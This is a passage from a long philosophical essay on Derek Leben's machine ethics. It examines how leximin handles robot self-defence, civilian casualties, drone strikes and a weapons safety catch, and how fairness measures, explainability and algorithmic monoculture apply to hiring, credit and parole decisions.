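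The best reply open to Leben is that the bargainers should choose a policy for all robots instead of judging each action separately. People can avoid being shot as attackers by not attacking anyone, whereas victims rarely have a choice. If would-be murderers know that a robot will shoot when nothing else works, fewer of them may try, and fewer people may die overall. Since some people will die under any policy, the worst outcomes are tied, and leximin then ranks the policy with fewer deaths higher. This reply fits Leben's account of punishment as a commitment that brings benefits over many encounters.

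However, some attackers don't respond to threats, for example because they are psychotic. The policy also does little for the five injured victims. Killing people to prevent injuries adds deaths, which leximin would accept only if the policy prevented at least as many deaths elsewhere. Leben would also have to redesign his ethics engine, because it evaluates the actions available at the moment.

### Enemy soldiers

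In war, Leben argues, enemy soldiers count as much as anyone else, because anybody might have grown up on the other side and shared its beliefs. A robot should therefore capture an enemy rather than kill him whenever it can, and harm him as little as possible. It can take more risks to do this than a human soldier can, since it has no life to lose. Leben describes capture before killing as a widely accepted principle of modern warfare, but this is an overstatement. The law forbids killing soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but lawyers dispute whether it requires an army to attempt capture first.

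On this account, respect for enemies depends entirely on what happens to them, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine decides to kill. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow instead draws on the foundations of just war theory, particularly the respect that combatants owe each other, to explain why killing by robot seems wrong in itself.

Leben also says that respecting the enemy's primary goods would prevent anyone from using military robots in wars of aggression. This is plausible if the robot evaluates the whole war, since calling off an invasion would usually spare the people with the most to lose. But a robot that evaluates one encounter at a time would classify a woman defending her town with a rifle as an active threat and disarm her, which would help the invaders. McMahan's view avoids this result, because someone who resists an unjust invasion has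 done nothing to make herself liable to attack.

### Counting the dead

Leben accepts civilian deaths only if more people would die otherwise. In a footnote, he says that the enemies killed in a strike count alongside the civilians, and calls this "a strange quirk of Leximin." Suppose a robot's strike would certainly kill ten fighters and two civilians, and that without the strike the fighters would certainly kill eight other civilians. If only civilians counted, the strike would kill two people and save eight. Leben also counts the fighters, so the strike would kill twelve and save eight, and the robot must not fire. It could fire only if the fighters would otherwise kill at least thirteen people. The sum rule gives the same answer if it also counts every death equally.

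The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. In the example, a commander would ask whether killing two civilians is excessive in order to kill ten fighters. The commander would treat the fighters' deaths as part of the reason for the strike, whereas Leben treats them as most of the case against it. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), militaries already use AI to help assess proportionality, so it matters in practice which deaths the software counts.

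Leben applies his view to American drone strikes under Barack Obama. He cites an official estimate that the strikes killed between 2,803 and 3,022 combatants and 117 civilians over eight years. He assumes for the sake of argument that these numbers are right, although the human rights group Reprieve suspected that the government was treating people as combatants until proven otherwise. On these figures, civilians were about 4 percent of the dead. By the footnote's method, though, all 2,920 to 3,139 deaths count, and the strikes taken together would have had to save more lives than that. Leben doesn't do this calculation. Oddly, Reprieve's complaint wouldn't affect the total, because reclassifying a dead combatant as a civilian doesn't change it, though the complaint would still matter a great deal to whether that person had posed any threat.

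Leben thinks whether the strikes were acceptable depends on how much harm the combatants would have done, how likely that harm was, and whether there was another way to stop them. He notes that the strikes may have created more enemies than they killed. He says that if the combatants were virtually certain to kill thousands of innocent people and nothing else could stop them, his view and utilitarianism would both lead to the choice with fewer civilian deaths.

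This agreement is more fragile than he suggests. In his car and rescue cases, Leben measures each person's loss by how much her chance of survival falls. Suppose a bomb will certainly kill 3,000 people in a city of 3 million, but nobody can tell which 3,000. Each resident then loses a tenth of a percentage point, while killing the bomber would lower his chance of survival by 99 points. With these losses, leximin requires sparing the bomber, and the sum rule requires killing him. Leben could avoid this by counting the deaths that will actually happen, however unpredictable the victims are. Someone would then die either way, and the tie rule would favor saving the 3,000. But he would have to make the same change for cars, and many of his verdicts there would no longer follow.

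### Keeping a person in charge

Leben doesn't recommend building fully autonomous weapons. In 2015, AI researchers warned in an open letter that such weapons would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators, and he suspects they were right. He adds that an ethics engine is useless if someone hacks or disables it. He prefers semi-autonomous weapons, which would use leximin to recommend or restrict actions while a person made the decision. He thinks these would bring many of the same benefits as fully autonomous weapons.

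Leben also noticed that a person "in the loop" might do little more than approve a machine's plan, and this has become a serious problem for his preference. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in that war, promising that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Cooper also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, which leaves much less time to question a recommendation. Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its main directive on autonomous weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he worries more about generals trusting their dashboards too much than about killer drones.

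The rules on such weapons remain unsettled. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's refusal to let its AI models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch condemned the Pentagon's decision in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Duncan reported in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that by that summer the Pentagon was revising its policy on AI weapons that can kill, the Senate was considering a bill to encourage autonomous systems with some guardrails, and American officials had warned the United Nations against global standards.

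Leben doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about military AI in 2025 or 2026. *Derek Leben* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, describes drones as one of the field's early concerns and fairness in companies as its central concern now.

### A weapon that refuses to fire

The chapter's most concrete proposal is a safety catch that would stop every weapon from firing unless the weapon identified its target as a current, active threat, such as a soldier holding a gun. A person would still have to pull the trigger. Leben says this catch would have made it impossible for Robert Bales, an American sergeant, to murder 16 civilians in Afghanistan in 2012.

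The catch would work best in cases like that one, where a soldier shoots unarmed people at close range. Leben cites a 2016 test in which a small American drone distinguished armed people from unarmed ones in a mock village, and correctly ignored a photographer crouching and pointing a camera at it. But a visible weapon is a poor test of whether someone is a threat. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals, and a soldier may still be holding one as he surrenders. Someone steering an attack drone from a laptop looks unarmed. A catch strict enough to protect the farmer will sometimes leave soldiers defenceless against a real attack.

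Long-range weapons are harder still, because they usually target places. During the Iran war, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iran, though the news agency AFP could not verify the toll. Peter Asaro, speaking to AFP, cited reports that the school had been clearly separate from the neighbouring military site for at least a decade. Chatham House noted in March that the school was reportedly on an American target list, and that nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. A safety catch that relied on the same list would have allowed the strike. To prevent it, the weapon would have needed its own up-to-date evidence of who was in the building.

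Leben would extend the catch to nuclear missiles. Nobody could launch one at a city, since most people in any city threaten no one. The catch would have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. Leben says that decision may be too difficult for any human or machine to judge. The catch would also prevent anyone from threatening a city with nuclear retaliation, even if the threat would have deterred an attack.

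## Business decisions and hiring

*Ethics for Robots* has no chapter on business. Leben occasionally uses commercial cases, such as the cigarette seller and the tattoo robot, mostly to illustrate consent. In both cases the customer is the main person who stands to lose, so the customer's consent largely determines whether the transaction is acceptable. Consent helps very little in hiring, where a company with one job and fifty applicants will disappoint forty-nine of them whatever they prefer.

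### Opportunity in the 2018 book

Opportunity is one of Leben's primary goods, so a machine can harm people by taking it away. He says an applicant has the opportunity if the employer considers her application, whether or not she gets the job. Without this restriction, every hire would count as a harm to all the other applicants.

Leben proposes using under-representation to estimate how much opportunity people have lost. Suppose women are half of the qualified engineers in a city but a tenth of the engineers at one company. The gap suggests that the company isn't giving women's applications proper consideration.

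It is only a suggestion, because the gap measures who has the jobs, which is not how Leben defines opportunity. A company could read every application carefully and still employ few women because few apply, or employ the expected number of women while throwing away half of all applications unread. Under-representation also describes a group, while leximin compares individuals. Every woman in the city would get the same score, including those who never wanted to be engineers, and Leben objects to treating people as interchangeable members of a group. Someone would also have to record each employee's sex to find the gap, although Leben wants to keep such facts from the machine.

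### Measures that conflict

Computer scientists have developed more precise measures of fairness, which Leben discussed in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). These measures apply to classifiers, programs that sort people into two categories, such as "hire" and "reject." Each measure compares how often the program is right or wrong about members of two groups.

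A hypothetical company receives 100 applications each from group A and group B. Fifty applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. The company's model accepts 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones in each group. It therefore selects 45 people from group A, 40 of them qualified, and 24 from group B, 16 of them qualified.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
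|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 45% | 24% | No |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive parity | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Positive predictive parity | Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% | No |
| Negative predictive parity | Share of those rejected who are unqualified | 82% | 95% | No |

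The company can't fix this by trying harder to be neutral. If *q* is the percentage of a group's applicants who are qualified, the share of those selected who are qualified is 0.8*q* / (0.8*q* + 0.1(100 − *q*)). This share rises with *q*, so as long as the model accepts some unqualified applicants, it will differ between groups with different values of *q*. If the company somehow identified and dropped six of the eight unqualified people it had selected from group B, 16 of the remaining 18 would be qualified, or 89 percent, the same as in group A. But the model would now accept 2.5 percent of unqualified applicants from group B and 10 percent from group A. Leben cites general proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova that no model can satisfy every measure, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

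Under the sum rule, none of these percentages matters in itself. Suppose a qualified hire gains the company and its customers 10 units, and an unqualified one loses them 10. Hiring all 69 people yields 430 units. If an unqualified hire loses 30 instead, the 24 people from group B bring in 160 units and lose 240. The company would then hire everyone selected from group A but no one from group B, even though two-thirds of group B's candidates are qualified. A utilitarian would also count what the job is worth to the person who gets it, and at 4 units each, hiring group B would again produce a net gain. But whether the 16 qualified people in group B were hired would still depend on the size of the loss from an unqualified hire.

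Leximin does no better here. The company considered all 200 applications, so by the 2018 definition of opportunity nobody has lost anything, and the rule has no losses to compare. If rejection counted as a loss, equally bad for everyone, leximin would favor whichever model rejected the fewest people, however badly the people hired did the job. With a fixed number of jobs, all models would tie and the company would choose between them at random. Leben doesn't work through such a case, but it shows why a rule for choosing between injuries is hard to use on job applications.

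### Matching measures to moral theories

The 2020 paper has its own example, an algorithm that advises on parole for 600 white and 200 black prisoners. It labels half of each group high risk, and 90 percent of those prisoners reoffend in both groups. But the algorithm wrongly labels 17 percent of the black prisoners who don't reoffend high risk, compared with 10 percent of the white ones, and it identifies 64 percent of black reoffenders and 93 percent of white ones. Leben defines negative predictive parity but doesn't apply it. The gap is largest on that measure, since half of the black prisoners labeled low risk reoffend, compared with 7 percent of the white ones.

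Leben argues that choosing between measures means choosing between moral theories:

- If designers answer only for what they intend, namely the classifications, they should equalise demographic parity and the two predictive measures.
- If they must above all avoid making people worse off, they should equalise wrongful punishments, or in hiring and lending, wrongful refusals.
- A libertarian asks only that gaps in the error rates be no larger than the gap that already exists between the groups.
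- Someone who cares about desert compares people who have earned the same treatment, and equality of opportunity is the broadest version of this.

The invented hiring model fails the test of intentions and passes the other three. Leben raises problems for several of these theories. His objection to desert, for example, is that nobody can separate work from luck, since hard-working people owe their diligence partly to their parents, schools and genes.

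Leben treats the sum rule and maximin as two further options, and assigns numbers to the parole example so that he can apply them. Detaining a dangerous prisoner has a value of +300 units, counting the effects on both the prisoner and the public, and releasing one has a value of −300. For a peaceful prisoner, the values are −200 for detention and +100 for release. Leben multiplies both values for peaceful prisoners by 1.4 if the prisoner is black, because wrongful detention adds to a history of deprivation.

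Leben gives a formula for maximin but doesn't calculate its result. The lowest value in his example comes from the black prisoners whom the algorithm wrongly labels low risk, since there are many of them and each is assigned a loss of 300. Maximin would therefore favor a model that detains more black prisoners. In *Ethics for Robots* the rule protected the worst-off individual, but in the paper it applies to categories of outcome that include harm to the public. Leben ends the paper without endorsing any principle, though *Ethics for Robots*, published two years earlier, defended maximin as the best solution to moral dilemmas.

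### Equal opportunity takes over from maximin

In *AI Fairness*, Leben takes a side. He says a company has to decide which measure is correct because it usually can't satisfy them all. Leben teaches business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, and Miller's article from the university, *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, lists his core principles as autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. A system that makes decisions about people must reach a "minimally acceptable level of accuracy," avoid irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity.

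This list omits maximin. Leben still draws on Rawls, but on a different part of his theory. Rawls first gives everyone equal basic liberties. He then allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged and if the better positions are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity. Maximin comes from the condition about the least advantaged, and Rawls ranked equal opportunity above it. For hiring and lending, Leben appears to have replaced maximin with equal opportunity. This is an improvement, and arguably makes Leben more faithful to Rawls than he was about cars, because Rawls never meant employers to fill jobs by asking which applicant would be worst off without one.

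Equality of opportunity, which the invented hiring model meets, is the measure that best fits the book's subtitle, *Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms*. The argument for it is that a qualified person should have the same chance of selection whichever group she belongs to. The 2020 paper uses an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show why demographic parity isn't enough. A luxury hotel could send a promotion to equal shares of white and black people, but choose wealthy white people who are likely to come and poorer black people who aren't.

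However, *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that the measure covers much less than Rawls meant by the same words. Rawls was concerned with whether people have equal access to things like education and healthcare. If only 20 people in group B are qualified because their schools were worse, the hiring model passes the statistical test, but Rawls would still object to the unequal schools. The measure is also hard to check. A company seldom learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so it has to estimate how many were qualified.

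Leben's theory requires only a minimum level of accuracy, so a company may have to accept a less accurate model to get a fairer one. According to the publisher's description, the book analyzes when such losses of accuracy are acceptable. The invented company would lose no accuracy under equality of opportunity, since its model already complies, but it would lose a lot under demographic parity. If it cut its selections from group A to 24 at random, it would lose about 19 qualified people. If it instead raised group B's number to 45 by drawing at random from those it had rejected, it would add 21 people, of whom about one would be qualified.

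A company that chose equality of opportunity could still face legal trouble. Under a long-standing American guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination, and group B's rate is only 53 percent of group A's. Such gaps are common. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied more than 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from the vendor Pymetrics, and found that more than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers were for positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny (Fortune, 2026). Leben leaves it to regulators to decide how existing discrimination law applies to such systems.

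He advises companies to choose a measure and be ready to defend it. In the 2020 paper, he warns them against being deliberately vague, waiting for an industry standard or averaging the measures together. Many still seem reluctant to commit to a measure. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks to manage* (2026) describes interviews with 41 technology experts, personnel managers, AI companies and advisers, and concludes that employers may be mistaking risk management for fairness. Leben also thinks companies can choose the wrong remedy. When Google adjusted its image generator to be fairer about race and gender, the generator produced absurd pictures, which he blames on the particular adjustment rather than on the attempt to be fairer.

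### Hiding group membership

In 2018 Leben believed that a machine without access to social facts couldn't discriminate. He blamed demographic inputs for the racial disparity in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people.

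COMPAS didn't use race. Its questionnaire covered criminal history and personal circumstances, including whether a parent had ever been in prison. Some of those answers differ on average between racial groups, so Leben was partly right if he meant family background. But removing such questions would not have been enough, because when recorded reoffending differs between two groups, an imperfect model whose high-risk labels are equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates of some kind. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it by citing the equal reliability of its labels, while ProPublica criticized its unequal error rates. By 2020 Leben was explaining the dispute as a conflict between these two measures.

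The Apple Card, another case in *AI Fairness*, shows the limits of withholding information. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that he had received a much higher credit limit than his wife, Jamie. According to RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), the couple were told that the application process didn't reveal gender or marital status, and that "it's just the algorithm." RAND replied that good intentions don't make a harmful outcome fair. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but it could only establish this by comparing the lender's treatment of men and women.

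Leben's principle of equal treatment keeps much of his earlier view, since a model must still ignore irrelevant attributes. Equal impact adds a check that the earlier view would have made impossible, because nobody can fill in the table of measures for the hiring model without knowing which applicants belong to group A and which to group B. The company can hide group membership from the model while it scores applications, but its auditors need the data.

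Deciding which attributes are irrelevant has also become harder. Miller mentions how long someone charges her phone at night and how much education her parents had. Discrimination law doesn't usually protect either attribute, and both might be useful in a model.

### Explaining a rejection

Leben offers a test for such attributes in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023). He begins with a Californian named Joseph, who had an excellent credit score of 820 but couldn't get a Bank of America credit card. The bank had relied partly on a score from another company, SageStream, which gave him no satisfactory explanation of how it had calculated the score. SageStream used a neural network trained partly on phone, cable and utility records, and Leben suspects that even the company's engineers would have struggled to explain the result.

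Leben argues that people in Joseph's position care more about whether the decision was fair than about how the model works. Two kinds of explanation would help them. One identifies something under the applicant's control that would have changed the result, such as a higher salary. The other shows that changing an irrelevant fact, such as race, would not have changed it. Both follow from the idea, which he attributes to Rawls and other liberal egalitarians, that only features plausibly under people's control justify treating them differently. He cites an experiment in which people were more satisfied with explanations that didn't reveal how the model worked than with a simple decision tree they could follow.

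On this account, Joseph has no right to a list of the most important factors or to advice on improving his score. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected an applicant, so the proposal would be a bigger change for employers than for lenders.

The emphasis on control causes problems. An airline has to reject pilots with poor eyesight, even though they can't help it. People can control their phone charging, but it seems a bad reason to refuse them a job. Leben therefore needs a separate account of what makes a fact relevant. He also has to answer the objection from his own 2020 paper that work and luck are hard to separate. It can also be too easy to explain that an irrelevant fact didn't affect a decision. If a lender's model doesn't receive an applicant's gender, changing her gender won't change the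 decision, even if her shopping habits reveal her gender. A useful test would have to change those habits too.

### Judging the algorithm or the system

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and came away disillusioned. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that an algorithm's statistics have little to do with what happens to people, and that researchers should study the whole institution that uses it. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he says, courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed, based on scores that defendants could hardly understand or challenge.

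Narayanan argues that many hiring products may not work. Some score applicants on a recorded video, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video tool, Retorio, found that adding a bookshelf to the background gave the same person a much higher score. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Employers also use such tools mostly for low-paid work in shops and call centers, so the indignity falls on poorer people, which a measure that compares groups within a single system can't detect.

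Leben's minimum for accuracy answers part of this. Suppose the invented company held a lottery and hired 35 percent of each group. It would satisfy three of the five measures (demographic parity, equality of opportunity and false positive parity) while ignoring every qualification. The lottery fails only if accuracy is a separate requirement, as it is for Leben. He also agrees with Narayanan that the problem is more than technical. In November 2025 he discussed *AI Fairness* on the podcast Bridging the Gaps. The podcast's summary describes fairness as a moral and political challenge as well as an engineering one, and the conversation covered how businesses can balance commercial goals with their social responsibilities.

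But a theory for evaluating models doesn't settle whether a court should detain people based on a prediction, or whether an employer should make applicants play balloon games. Narayanan thinks Leben's measures can alert people to a discriminatory system, but that engineers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. The philosopher Will Fleisher similarly argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that it is a mistake to treat any of these criteria as necessary or sufficient for fairness. This seems right for the hiring example, where the difference between 45 and 24 percent is a good reason to investigate the company, its recruiting and the local schools, but not to start hiring at random.

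The Pymetrics study supports Narayanan's demand to look beyond single systems. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) explains that when many employers buy from the same few vendors, the same applicants can be rejected repeatedly. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and it scores each person identically every time, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. Each employer could still pass every test in the table, and the total number of offers would be the same in both cases.

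Leximin, applied to the whole market, would favor the independent decisions because they leave far fewer people without an offer. A utilitarian would probably agree, since a person's first job offer is worth much more than their tenth. Leben's older rule is more useful here than in the choice between two applicants, but no single employer can apply it.
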